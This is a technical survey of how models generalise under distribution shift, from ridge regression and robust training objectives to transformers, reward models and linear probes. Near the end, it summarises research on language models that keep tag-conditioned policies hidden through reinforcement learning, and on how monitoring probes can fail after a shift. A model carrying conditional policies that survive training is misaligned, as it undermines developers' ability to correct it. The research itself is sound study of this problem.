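If a feature stops predicting the label, learning their relationship in the training data more accurately can increase the test error. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) derives when this happens in ridge regression. The true weights change between training and test, but the feature variances don't. Let κ be the length of the new true weight vector divided by the length of the old one, and let θ be the angle between them.

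Suppose first that all features have the same variance. In units of the original signal variance, a model with no training data predicts zero and has an excess test error of κ². With unlimited data, it learns the old weights exactly and has an error of 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ². The second error is smaller only if

κ cos θ > ½.

With the penalty that is best for the training distribution, the error moves steadily from the first value to the second as the training set grows. More data therefore helps above this threshold and hurts below it, at any level of label noise. If the true weights keep their direction, more data helps only when they keep more than half their length. If they keep their length, more data helps only when they turn by less than 60 degrees. If some features lose their link to the label and the rest are unaffected, more data helps only when the unaffected features account for more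 than half of the original signal.

Ridge regression needs more data to learn the weights of low-variance features, so when the variances differ, the effect of more data can reverse. In this example, one feature has variance 1 and another has variance 0.1, and each contributes 1 unit to the variance of the signal in training. At test time, one of them stops predicting the label. The best penalty falls as the amount of training data grows, so lower rows of the table correspond to more data. The table's figures exclude the error from label noise, which the concept shift does not affect.

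| Penalty | Error without a shift | Low-variance feature loses its link | High-variance feature loses its link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the low-variance feature stops predicting the label after the shift, adding training data reduces the error at first, because the model mainly learns the high-variance feature, which still predicts the label. Adding more data then increases the error, because the model also learns the low-variance feature. If the high-variance feature is the one that stops predicting the label, the error is highest at intermediate amounts of data, when the model has learned that feature but not yet the low-variance one. Nguyen and colleagues found both patterns in their full calculation, which includes noise and large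 numbers of features.

They also tested logistic regression on images of digits and clothing. They shuffled the low-variance principal components between test images, which removed the components' link to the label without changing their variance. When they left only a few high-variance components intact, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate.

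## Which changes to training reduce the failure?

ERM counts every training example equally and minimises only the average loss. Engineers can change the weighting or the objective to prepare for a shift, but which change helps depends on what they know about the shift. They may have unlabelled inputs from where the model will be deployed, such as a year of coastal weather records without demand figures. They may know which group each training example came from, such as a town or a hospital. Without either kind of information, they must create variety within the training data or make assumptions about which shifts are possible.

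### When the test inputs are known

Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by the ratio of its input's test density to its training density, so that the weighted average loss estimates the test risk. Shimodaira showed that this helps when the model's form is wrong. Lei and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio by mixing equal numbers of training and test inputs, labelling the training inputs 0 and the test inputs 1, and fitting a regression to those labels. If the fitted value for an input is a, the estimated ratio is a/(1 − a).

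When the model's form is correct, weighting only adds noise. To see how much, take one Gaussian feature with mean zero and a correct linear model, and let v be the variance ratio. The large-sample formula of Lei and colleagues then gives

variance of weighted estimate = variance of least-squares estimate / [v(2 − v)]^(3/2).

Weighting makes the variance 1.5 times as large when v = 1.5 and 12 times as large when v = 1.9. From v = 2 upwards the variance is infinite, because a few extreme inputs have very large weights. The ratio v was 400 for humidity in the demand model and 20 in the sine example. Importance weighting therefore fails when a feature that hardly varied in training starts to vary a lot.

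Engineers can also use the test variances to decide which weights to shrink. The worst-case estimator of Lei and colleagues starts from the least-squares weights and multiplies weight i by 1 − c/√λ̃ᵢ, where λ̃ᵢ is the test variance of feature i, or by zero if that factor is negative. The constant c depends on the label noise, the variances and an assumed limit on the size of the true weights. Ridge regression bases its shrinkage on the training variances instead of the test variances.

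This makes a large difference when many features mostly add noise. Suppose one feature has variance 0.1 in training and 1 at test, while 10,000 others have variance 1 in training and 0.01 at test. Let σ²/n be 0.01, and let the true weight vector have length at most 1.

| Fit | Worst-case excess test error |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.10 |
| Always predict zero | 1.00 |
| Ridge, best penalty | 0.99 |
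| Estimator of Lei and colleagues | 0.09 |

The 10,000 features add 1.00 to the least-squares error through noise, although dropping them would add at most 0.01. Ridge regression can suppress them only with a penalty so large that it also removes the weight on the one important feature. The worst-case estimator keeps 90% of the important feature's weight and 0.1% of the weight on the other 10,000.

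No estimator can recover information that is missing from the training data. In the demand model with 100 inland examples, noise of variance 1, and squared true weights that sum to at most 2, the same method lowers the worst-case error on the coast only from 4.0 to 2.7. A well-tuned ridge penalty does equally well in this case.

The estimator of Lei and colleagues beat ridge regression in simulations with 50 features, 2,000 labelled training examples and 2,000 unlabelled test inputs, and by more when the training and test covariance matrices differed more. However, Lei and colleagues tuned each method with 200 labelled test examples, which many real projects would not have.

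Liu and colleagues call a matrix that transforms the fitted weights in this way a preconditioner. They prove that the best preconditioner has the lowest worst-case error of any method, up to a constant factor, even when the training and test covariance matrices have different axes. One can compute it from these two matrices by convex optimisation, but Liu and colleagues leave a practical version for large models to future work.

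Liu and colleagues also studied when ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from one example, is close to this optimum. SGD behaves like a preconditioner that keeps the weights of features whose training variance exceeds some threshold and leaves the other weights near zero. If the training variances fall off as a power law, this can be nearly optimal without any knowledge of the test inputs. This can hold even if the variance ratios grow without limit for the features that varied least in training, as long as those features can contribute only a little to the test signal.

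When the features that SGD has not yet learned could contribute a lot to the test error, that error may barely fall for a long time. In one of the paper's examples, the i-th feature has training variance 1/i², and SGD learns roughly the first n^(1/3) features from n examples. If the first 100 features all vary equally at test, the error hardly falls until there are about a million examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and then it drops quickly.

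### When the training groups are known

Using group labels to fit separate models does not always reduce error. Ramchandran and Mukherjee simulated 2,000 training examples in two equal clusters, with between 250 and 6,000 features. Averaging two ridge regressions, one per cluster, gave between 1.06 and 1.62 times the error of one ridge regression on all the data. They got the same results when they split the data at random, so the higher error came from fitting each regression to half the data.

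Separate fits did better than the pooled fit only without a penalty, mainly when the number of features was close to the total number of examples. The pooled fit's error peaks at that point, while each separate fit is already well past its own peak. The clusters differed only in their average inputs. Pooling can be worse if groups follow different rules relating inputs to outputs. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that pooled ERM is then worse than a model that also uses information about which group an input comes from.

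When one model has to serve every group, the simplest remedy is to give rare groups more weight. In the matching model with two types of class, an engineer who knew the types could reweight the training pairs to imitate an even mixture. The model would then learn the even-mixture weights, which have a slightly higher loss than ERM's before the flip and a much lower one after it. But reweighting also makes training noisier. With a 10% minority, only 1% of different-class pairs consist of two minority-type classes, so each of those pairs needs a weight of 25. Averages over the reweighted pairs are about as noisy as if the engineer had discarded 87% of the different-class pairs.

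Equalising group sizes may not be enough. In the demand example, the two towns supplied equal shares of the data, yet the pooled weight was close to the first town's true weight. Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the highest group risk. If the label noise is the same in both towns, this gives a weight of 0.82 and an excess error of 0.067 in each town, compared with ERM's 0.005 in the first and 0.091 in the second.

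*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2026) explains that the highest risk over all mixtures of the training groups equals the highest risk of any single group, so worst-group training protects against every change in the groups' shares. This guarantee does not cover changes in the inputs within a group. If the second town's temperature variance rises from 0.1 to 2, its excess error under worst-group training becomes 1.34. That is lower than ERM's 1.81, but a weight of 0.5 would have kept the excess error at 0.5 in both towns.

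Worst-group training can also go wrong when one group has much noisier labels. If the noise variance is 10 in the second town and 1 in the first, the second town always has the higher risk. The method then minimises the second town's risk by setting the weight to zero, which gives the first town an excess error of 2. Freni and colleagues therefore also study regret, which is a group's risk minus the lowest risk that any model of the chosen form could achieve on that group. They prove that the guarantee for mixtures holds for regret too.

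### Penalties on differences between groups

Some methods use group labels to look for features whose relation to the label is stable. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation of the inputs on which the same final classifier is best in every group. In its practical form, it multiplies the model's output by a number, fixed at 1, and penalises any group in which changing that number would lower the loss. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) minimises

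average of the group risks + β × variance of the group risks.

The earlier example, in which the shortcut's agreement with the label fell from 90% in training to 10% at test, shows why these penalties can help. Suppose the training examples come from two equally sized groups, with 95% agreement in one and 85% in the other. The table shows linear models trained with the squared loss on unlimited data, with very large penalties for IRM and V-REx.

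| Method | Weights (reliable, shortcut) | Error in training | Error at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (0.42, 0.47) | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| Worst-group training | (0.50, 0.35) | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| IRM | (0.50, 0.35) | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| V-REx | (0.67, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With the ERM weights, the risk is 0.155 in the first group and 0.263 in the second. V-REx drops the shortcut because that removes the difference with the smallest increase in training error. IRM keeps the shortcut because weights of 0.50 and 0.35 also satisfy its condition and give a lower training error than dropping it. With those weights, rescaling the predictions would not reduce the risk in either group, so the IRM penalty is zero.

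The result for V-REx depends on the penalty weight β and on how much the groups differ. Dropping the shortcut adds 0.124 to the average training risk and removes a variance in risk across groups of only 0.003, so it achieves a lower V-REx objective than the ERM weights only if β is above 42. If the groups had 91% and 89% agreement, β would have to exceed 1,000. With real data, sampling noise could easily hide such a small difference between groups.

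*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) connects this penalty to worst-group training. Worst-group training considers mixtures of the observed groups with no negative weights. Allowing negative weights extends it beyond those groups. For example, giving the second group a weight of 2 and the first a weight of −1 yields a risk of 0.37, which is the risk the ERM model would have in an imaginary group with 75% agreement. Xie and colleagues showed that minimising the worst risk over such extrapolations amounts to penalising the standard deviation of the group risks, with a suitable choice of penalty.

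There is a proof that IRM can fail catastrophically unless the test groups are sufficiently similar to the training groups. When noise levels differ between groups, V-REx can equalise the risks by making predictions worse in the less noisy group.

### When neither is known

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that reliable learning is generally impossible without information about the shift. Their bound on ERM's excess test error grows in proportion to the distance between the training and test distributions, and they give an example where the error itself grows this way. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data. Their bound for this method includes only the part of the shift beyond that distance, but adds a penalty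 that increases with the distance chosen. The engineer therefore still has to guess how large the shift will be in order to choose a suitable distance.

Slavutsky and Benjamini instead create groups from the training classes. For this to work, some training classes must already have the rare value of the unknown attribute. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw many small subsets of classes at random. The simulations used 68 subsets of two classes each.
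2. For each class in a subset, draw equal numbers of same-class and different-class pairs. Both inputs in a different-class pair must come from that subset.
3. Compute the average contrastive loss and an approximate AUC for each subset.
4. Add a penalty on the variation in AUC across subsets to the average loss, and take a gradient step.

The subsets have to be small so that their mixtures differ. In a subset of two classes, the minority share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In subsets of 100 classes drawn from a population with a 10% minority, the share would nearly always be between 4% and 16%, so nearly every subset would resemble the full training set.

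Even with small subsets, the most informative ones, which contain two minority-type classes, are rare. If a step uses 68 two-class subsets, the chance that at least one of them is of this kind is about 50% when 10% of classes are minority-type, but only 16% when 5% are.

Drawing subsets does not change how often each type appears on average, so by itself it should have little effect. In the simulations with a 10% minority, subset sampling without a penalty gave an AUC of 0.810 after the shift, compared with 0.808 for ERM. With a 5% minority, it was slightly worse than ERM.

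The penalty uses AUC because the contrastive loss can differ between subsets even when the model separates same-class pairs from different-class pairs equally well in each. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and all same-class distances are 0.1. If the different-class distances are 0.6 in one subset and 0.3 in another, the AUC is 1 in both, but different-class pairs add to the loss only in the second. Balancing the losses would train the model to reduce a difference that does not affect the ranking of pairs. AUC changes in jumps, which gradient descent cannot use, so Slavutsky and Benjamini replace each jump with a smooth S-shaped curve.

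They tested the method in simulations based on the two-type model and on two sets of photographs. In the butterfly data, each species is a class, and the mix of two butterfly families changes from 10% and 90% to 90% and 10%. The face data are the celebrity photographs already described, from the CelebA dataset. The last column of the table shows how much of the AUC lost under ERM the method recovered.

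| Experiment | Minority share in training | ERM, no shift | ERM, after shift | AUC penalty, after shift | Share of drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 5% | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.767 | 17% |
| Simulation | 10% | 0.948 | 0.808 | 0.838 | 21% |
| Simulation | 30% | 0.913 | 0.883 | 0.881 | None |
| CelebA faces | 5% | 0.826 | 0.666 | 0.697 | 19% |
| Butterfly species | 10% | 0.869 | 0.786 | 0.838 | 63% |

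When there was no shift, the method's AUC was within 0.002 of ERM's in the simulations and slightly higher on both sets of photographs. But about four-fifths or more of the drop under shift remained, except on the butterflies. With a 30% minority, there was little to recover because ERM's training data already included plenty of minority-type pairs.

The improvements on both sets of photographs were statistically significant, though results varied between runs. On CelebA, the gain was 0.031 and the standard deviation of the method's AUC was 0.027.

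The simulations used a linear map with 16 outputs, so Slavutsky and Benjamini could inspect its weights. ERM gave most weight to the majority features. With the AUC penalty, the majority features received less weight than the shared and minority features, as the two-type model would suggest. This comparison is only a rough guide, because their importance score adds up signed weights, and large positive and negative weights on the same feature can cancel. On the photographs, most of the reduction in loss came from different-class pairs within the minority type.

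On the same subsets, penalising the variance of the losses, as V-REx does, gave 0.676 on CelebA and 0.805 on the butterflies. An IRM penalty gave 0.659 and 0.795, so it did worse than ERM on CelebA. Dropout and penalties on large weights did not notably improve results after the shift.

Every experiment changed a single two-valued attribute. Real data may change in age, lighting and hair colour at once, and small subsets would then mix several kinds of variation. The method also needs a penalty strength. Slavutsky and Benjamini chose one without using the true attribute by treating the 10% of examples that scored highest on the data's first principal component as an artificial minority. This works only if robustness to that artificial split carries over to the real one.

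### How often do these methods beat ERM?

Researchers in domain generalisation usually train a model on several kinds of data, called domains, and test it on a domain that was absent from training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* quotes the finding that no algorithm in DomainBed, a standard test suite, beat ERM by more than 1%.

PACS, a dataset in the suite, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists average accuracies of 85.5% for ERM, 84.4% for group DRO and 83.5% for IRM. CORAL, which makes the covariances of a network's features similar across domains, reached 86.2%. On the larger DomainNet dataset, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists 40.9% for ERM, 33.9% for IRM and 33.3% for group DRO.

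Many of these scores are several years old, but recent tests gave similar results. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives on motion-sensor data in two settings. No alternative was significantly better than ERM in either setting, and several were significantly worse in one. In that setting, the closest competitor, ERM++, averaged 0.8 percentage points more than ERM, which was not a significant difference. It gained about 2 points with two of the network designs.

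Some reported gains over ERM shrink when the same team trains both methods. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested IB-ERM, which adds a further penalty to ERM, on TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs from different camera locations. The published accuracy of IB-ERM was 56.4%, more than 10 points above the benchmark's figure of 46.1% for ERM. When the team trained both methods, IB-ERM reached 50.3% and ERM 49.0%. On another dataset, OfficeHome, IB-ERM did worse than ERM. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the earlier finding that well-tuned ERM matches its rivals turned the field's attention to careful evaluation.

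Robust methods are meant to improve accuracy in the worst domain, and average accuracy may not show whether they do. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives the example of one model with 30% error in every domain and another with no errors in half of the domains and 50% error in the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is only 25%, although its worst-case error is much higher. This difference between average and worst-case error does not explain the results on PACS, where ERM's lowest accuracy was 79.3%, on sketches, compared with 78.3% for group DRO and 76.1% for IRM in the same domain.

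A more likely explanation is that the training domains seldom differ in the way the test domain does. The differences between photographs, paintings and cartoons may reveal little about which features will fail on sketches. In the shortcut example, the shortcut's reliability already varied between the training groups, so a penalty could use that variation to identify it. In the matching experiments, the training data already contained some classes of the type that later became common. Methods that add to ERM are most likely to help when the training data contains this kind of variation, especially if the group that matters at test makes up only a few per cent of that data. Without such variation, well-tuned ERM is usually the better choice.

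## How far do the linear results carry over to neural networks?

The last layer of a neural network is usually a linear model whose inputs are hidden features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the original input. If an engineer freezes the earlier layers and fits only the last one, the linear results apply to it directly, with hidden features in place of measurements such as temperature and humidity. When all the layers are trained together, the linear results are only an analogy, and how well it holds has to be tested by experiment.

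### Retraining the last layer

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether networks fail under distribution shift because they learn the wrong features or because they give good features the wrong weights. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, with ERM on several DomainBed datasets. They then froze the hidden features and fitted a new last layer to labelled examples from both the training domains and the test domain. They called this "cheating" because domain generalisation methods are not supposed to use labels from the test domain. They scored the result on separate examples.

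The new last layer improved on the best existing results by about 10–15%. It usually came close to a network trained end to end on all the domains, though it fell about 5% short on a few. The same procedure did not reliably work on the pretrained network's original features, so having many features to choose from does not by itself explain the improvement. Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that ERM may already learn good enough features, and that the main problem is the weights on them.

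This experiment does not show that feature variance caused the wrong weights. The remedy Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed, Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE), provides some evidence on that. DARE transforms each training domain's hidden features so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. It then fits one linear classifier, constrained so that a domain's average features do not affect the prediction. Accuracy fell when they left out either the transformation or the constraint, so differences in variance and differences in averages both seem to matter. But the average of the training domains' adjustments was close to the covariance of the unseen test domain, while the average features varied a good deal between domains. A large change in which hidden features vary most is therefore probably not the main cause of failure on these datasets.

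Later work found limits to the claim that ERM's features are good enough. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that retraining the last layer is sometimes not enough, and that features from intermediate layers are less sensitive to distribution shifts than those just before the last layer.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a clearer failure in a language model trained on text that combined facts with templates, with the diversity of the text set to 0.1. Retraining only the last layer can correct the weights on learned features, but it cannot add missing ones. Doing this on text with a diversity of 0.9 barely improved performance, so the network had apparently never learned the features it needed. In the reverse experiment, a last layer fitted to low-diversity text performed perfectly on features that the network had learned from diverse text. Performance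 dropped when the whole network then continued training on low-diversity text.

### Hidden features get their variance from training

In the regression examples, a feature's variance was a property of the data, but in a network, a hidden feature's variance also depends on the learned weights of the earlier layers. Suppose a hidden feature is a weighted sum of the inputs, with negative values set to zero (a ReLU unit). If we multiply its incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function, but the feature's variance is 100 times as large.

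Training can also give a feature a high variance because the feature is useful, as a very small network shows. Let each input xᵢ have its own hidden feature uᵢxᵢ, and let the output be the sum of vᵢuᵢxᵢ, so that the effective weight on xᵢ is uᵢvᵢ. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps uᵢ² − vᵢ² constant. If both start at the same tiny value and uᵢvᵢ reaches the true weight wᵢ*, then uᵢ² ends up at about |wᵢ*|, and the hidden feature has variance

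uᵢ²λᵢ ≈ |wᵢ*|λᵢ.

Two inputs with variance 1 and true weights of 4 and 0.25 would produce hidden features with variances of about 4 and 0.25. The first feature varies more because the network relies on it more, but someone who looked only at the last layer might think the larger variance caused the reliance.

This effect can be extreme in classifiers. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) splits the covariance of the hidden features into variation between classes and variation within them. With C classes, the class averages span at most C − 1 directions. If training removes nearly all variation within classes (neural collapse), a classifier with ten classes has essentially all of its hidden variance in nine directions. A feature that would matter after a shift may then hardly vary in the hidden features of the training data, even if it varied a lot in the inputs.

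Neural collapse, in which features lose their variation within each class, could explain why retraining the last layer works if ERM fitted the original last layer to collapsed features. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tested this by measuring within-class variability throughout training for ResNet-50 on two photograph datasets and for the language model BERT on two text datasets. After the first few epochs, the measure stayed roughly constant, and its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. The paper concludes that collapse is unlikely to have much influence on ERM's classifier in these standard tests. This is one of the few direct measurements of variance in hidden features, and it counts against a variance-based explanation.

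### Blur and noise in images

This difficulty doesn't arise at the input layer, because training cannot change the variance of the pixels. Mallinar and colleagues worked at this layer to test their theory of which covariate shifts help or hurt interpolators, which are models that fit their training data exactly. They trained linear interpolators on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and tested them on blurred and noisy copies of the test images. They also measured the variance along the principal axes of each set of images.

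Blurring the test images reduced their variance and improved accuracy. Adding noise increased the variance in the directions that had varied least in training, and accuracy fell. These results agree with the theory, although real images violate its assumptions that the covariance matrices before and after the shift share the same axes and that a linear rule generates the labels.

The linear theory predicts that a shift that lowers the variance of the leading features and raises that of the others will help only if there are very many small-variance directions relative to the size of the training set. Mallinar and colleagues created such a shift by applying blur and noise together, and tested it with training sets of 500 and 2,000 images. It helped at one size and did not help at the other. They report that it helped with the larger set, but this looks like a slip, because the number of pixels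 is fixed and the smaller set therefore has more directions per image. They also added noise to the high-variance directions of blurred images, which reverses the two changes, and accuracy again changed as predicted.

The first neural network experiments used artificial Gaussian data with known variances and a linear rule, and trained three-layer ReLU networks until they fitted the noisy training labels almost exactly. When the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, the networks behaved like linear interpolators. Their error fell under the shifts predicted to help and rose under those predicted to hurt. When there were more examples than input dimensions, both kinds of shift increased the error, though the shifts predicted to hurt still increased it more.

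Both blur and noise reduced the accuracy of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The full dataset has 50,000 training images of 3,072 pixel values each, so it has far more examples than input dimensions. For these networks, the linear theory ranked the two shifts correctly but wrongly predicted that blur would improve accuracy.

We can't tell which pattern to expect from a network's parameter count. In linear regression, each input feature has one weight, so the number of weights equals the input dimension. A three-layer network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about 1.1 million weights. Doubling the width raises this to about 4.2 million, but the inputs still vary in only 100 directions. Benign overfitting requires many small-variance directions in the input, and widening the network does not add any. In the experiments with artificial data, changing the width of the hidden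 layers did not change the pattern.

Width does matter in the random-feature model of Tripuraneni and colleagues, a network with fixed random hidden weights and a trained last layer. They proved that once such a model has more random features than training examples, adding more features never widens the gap between its error under a hard shift and its error without one, if the overall scale of the inputs stays the same. This holds even when there are twice as many examples as input dimensions. It is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns networks in which every layer learns. Most practical networks have many more weights than examples but fewer input dimensions than examples, and in that case the linear interpolator is a poor guide to how a network behaves.

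### Linear trends between accuracy before and after a shift

If we plot many image classifiers by their accuracy on an original test set and on a shifted one, the points often lie close to a straight line. For example, Tripuraneni and colleagues cite the finding that a gain of 1.0 percentage point on CIFAR-10 tends to come with a gain of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in nearly the same way.

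Ordinary least squares already produces a linear relationship between the errors before and after a covariate shift. The shift multiplies the model's excess error by the average variance ratio, so as the number of training examples changes, the two errors move along a straight line whose slope is that ratio.

Tripuraneni and colleagues proved a similar result for random-feature regression without a penalty. As the number of random features grows beyond the number of examples, the error after the shift is an exact linear function of the error before it. If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. The relation stays nearly linear with a small penalty but is no longer linear when there are fewer random features than examples.

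They compared this with the published accuracies of many networks on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. The slope was above 1 on a greyscale version of the images and below 1 on a set of images whose labels people agreed on. The agreement is suggestive, but they classed these shifts as hard and easy without measuring feature variances. The theorem is also about the squared error of one kind of model at different sizes, while the data are classification accuracies of different networks.

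LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, give a rival explanation with separate causes for regression and classification. In their regression model, the training inputs vary only within a subspace (a limited set of directions), and the test inputs vary within a different subspace that overlaps it. In one simulation, the test inputs have twice the training variance in seven-ninths of the training directions and no variance in the rest. The slope is 2 × 7/9 = 1.56, which is again the average variance ratio. Test directions that were absent from training add a constant error that more training on the original data cannot remove.

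In object detectors that draw boxes around people in photographs, the squared errors of the boxes on two datasets, COCO and VOC, were roughly linearly related. In one detector, YOLOv5, the top 100 principal directions of 512 hidden features contained about 96% of the variance on each dataset. The two sets of directions overlapped heavily, with a similarity of 0.855 (1 means identical). This fits the subspace model and suggests that the shift did not move most of the variance to new hidden directions.

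For classification, LeJeune and colleagues derive a linear relation between transformed error rates. If the test inputs do not vary in any new directions, then

log tan(πR′) = log tan(πR) + ½ log(κ/γ),

where R and R′ are the error rates before and after the shift. Here κ is the average test variance over the training directions, and γ is the same average with each direction weighted by its squared true weight. The ratio κ/γ exceeds 1 when test variance moves towards features that matter little for the label. At κ/γ = 5, a classifier with a 10% error rate before the shift would have 20% after it, and one with 5% would have about 11%.

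LeJeune and colleagues tested the predicted curve on seven image networks trained to tell even from odd handwritten digits on one dataset and evaluated on a harder one. The curve fitted six of them well over the course of training. It fitted ResNet-50 poorly, which LeJeune and colleagues attribute to changes in that network's features during training. The test is weak because they chose two constants for each network to make the curve fit, rather than calculating them from measured variances.

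The simplest version of the theorem gives every training direction the same variance, so no feature can gain extra weight by varying more, but the linear trend still appears. A linear trend is therefore not evidence that a model over-weights high-variance features.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data and nuisance features together can also reverse this trend, so that models that are more accurate on the original distribution are less accurate on the shifted one. Their proof is for linear classifiers. The finding resembles the regression result that fitting noise does little harm until the features used to fit it begin to vary.

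### Regression inside a language model's prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. To study this, they train a transformer, the usual network design for language models, on prompts that each contain a small regression problem. Each prompt lists several inputs with their labels, then a new input whose label the transformer must predict. The true weights of the regression problem, called the task here, change from prompt to prompt.

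Letey and colleagues drew the tasks from a Gaussian distribution with one covariance matrix in pretraining and another at test. The input features all had equal variance, and only the task weights varied more in some directions than in others. For a simplified transformer with linear attention, they derived an exact formula for the error that holds when the numbers of dimensions, examples and tasks are all large. Part of the formula multiplies the variance of the test tasks in each direction by a coefficient that is larger where the pretraining tasks varied less, then sums the results. A model pretrained on tasks that differ mainly in the weight on temperature would therefore do badly on tasks that differ mainly in the weight on humidity.

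They then trained an ordinary two-layer transformer and tested it on many task distributions. Their mismatch measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the resulting errors. The average ratio of test to pretraining task variance, a simpler measure with the same form as the least-squares multiplier, reached 0.96, while a general-purpose measure of similarity between the two matrices reached only 0.39. The researchers set the variances themselves, so they knew them exactly, and the nonlinear network followed the linear prediction closely. However, the transformer was small, and it was trained and tested only on linear regression tasks.

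The same theory shows that pretraining on the test distribution is not always best. When there are few different pretraining tasks, concentrating them in fewer directions can reduce the error, because the model learns a few directions well instead of many poorly. But too much concentration leaves out directions that the test tasks need.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, studied tasks whose weights are confined to a subspace. With long prompts and little noise, their linear-attention model in effect discards any part of the task weights outside the directions covered in pretraining. If the test tasks lie at an angle θ to a single training subspace, the model misses a share sin²θ of the signal, which is 25% at 30 degrees and 100% at 90 degrees. If pretraining instead draws each task from one of two subspaces, the model can handle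 tasks that combine directions from both, even though pretraining included no such combinations. They found the same in a nonlinear transformer with the GPT-2 architecture.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, restricted the inputs instead of the tasks. They trained a transformer on 20-dimensional inputs that varied in only 10 directions and tested it on inputs that varied in the other 10. The transformer's error rose sharply, but least squares, fitted afresh to each prompt, still predicted well. The labelled examples in each prompt therefore contained enough information, so the transformer's weakness must come from pretraining.

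Hill and colleagues also examined the hidden features just before the output. On prompts like those in pretraining, these features varied mainly along the same two directions every time. On the shifted prompts, the main directions changed from prompt to prompt, and the error tended to be larger the further they were from the usual two. This link between hidden variance and failure is a correlation, so the unstable directions may be a symptom of inputs that the earlier layers cannot process properly.

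### Reward models and selected behaviours

Developers use reward models to score a language model's responses, often as part of its training. An explicit reward model puts a linear layer, the reward head, on top of the language model's hidden features. An implicit reward model, which has no reward head, scores a response by how much more probable it is under the language model than under a reference model.

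Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models on the same data. The explicit models, which use a linear head, were more robust when the test responses were paraphrases or translations. When the test moved to mathematics or programming, the implicit models did as well or better. A linear head is therefore more robust only to some shifts.

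Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the way each model learns. If training changes only the linear head, a step that raises the score of one response also raises the score of any other response with similar hidden features, including a paraphrase. An implicit model's score depends more on the specific words, so raising it for one response may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. They support this with theory and controlled experiments. Their explanation does not depend on feature variance, which could contribute only if wording and meaning varied by different amounts in the hidden features.

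*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, describes a failure even further from the linear theory. The researchers trained a language model to follow different policies in different circumstances, then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In one experiment, the same questions came with one of two formatting tags, and reinforcement learning on questions with either tag reduced performance on questions with the other to zero.

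According to the paper, training changed which policy the model expressed and left the underlying policies intact. This somewhat resembles training on a mixture of populations, because success on the training distribution determines which behaviour prevails. But the pooled linear models failed because they had to use the same weights for every population, whereas this model could detect the tag and act differently. The explanation does not involve variance, and the paper notes that its deliberately simple construction may not resemble natural failures.

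### Linear probes on activations

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts something, such as whether a request is harmful, from a frozen language model's hidden features, or activations. Probes are therefore the closest match to the linear theory among these language-model examples. Developers use them to monitor deployed models because they take little compute to run.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a probe can read a variable accurately even when that variable accounts for little of the variance in the activations. With enough nonlinear features, even random ones, a linear model can predict almost any smooth target. High accuracy on the original data therefore does not show that a probe relies on a high-variance feature. If it relies on a low-variance one, any error in that feature's weight would cause larger prediction errors after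 a shift that raises the feature's variance.

*Pretty Linear Liars* measures the variance along each principal direction of model activations, including those of the language model Llama-2-7B. It uses these variances to explain why unpenalised least-squares probes, which tend to over-weight directions that vary very little, find "intervention-unfaithful" directions. Changing the activations along these directions does not change the model's behaviour as one would expect from the probe.

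Covariance can also account for how well a probe transfers to new data. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares the weights w of an existing probe with the weights v of a probe fitted to the new data. For uncorrelated features with test variances λ̃ᵢ, the measure is

Σᵢ λ̃ᵢwᵢvᵢ / √(Σᵢ λ̃ᵢwᵢ² × Σᵢ λ̃ᵢvᵢ²).

Suppose the two probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their weights on the second feature have opposite signs. If the features have test variances of 1 and 0.01, the similarity is 0.98, because the second feature hardly affects the predictions. Swapping the variances changes the similarity to −0.98.

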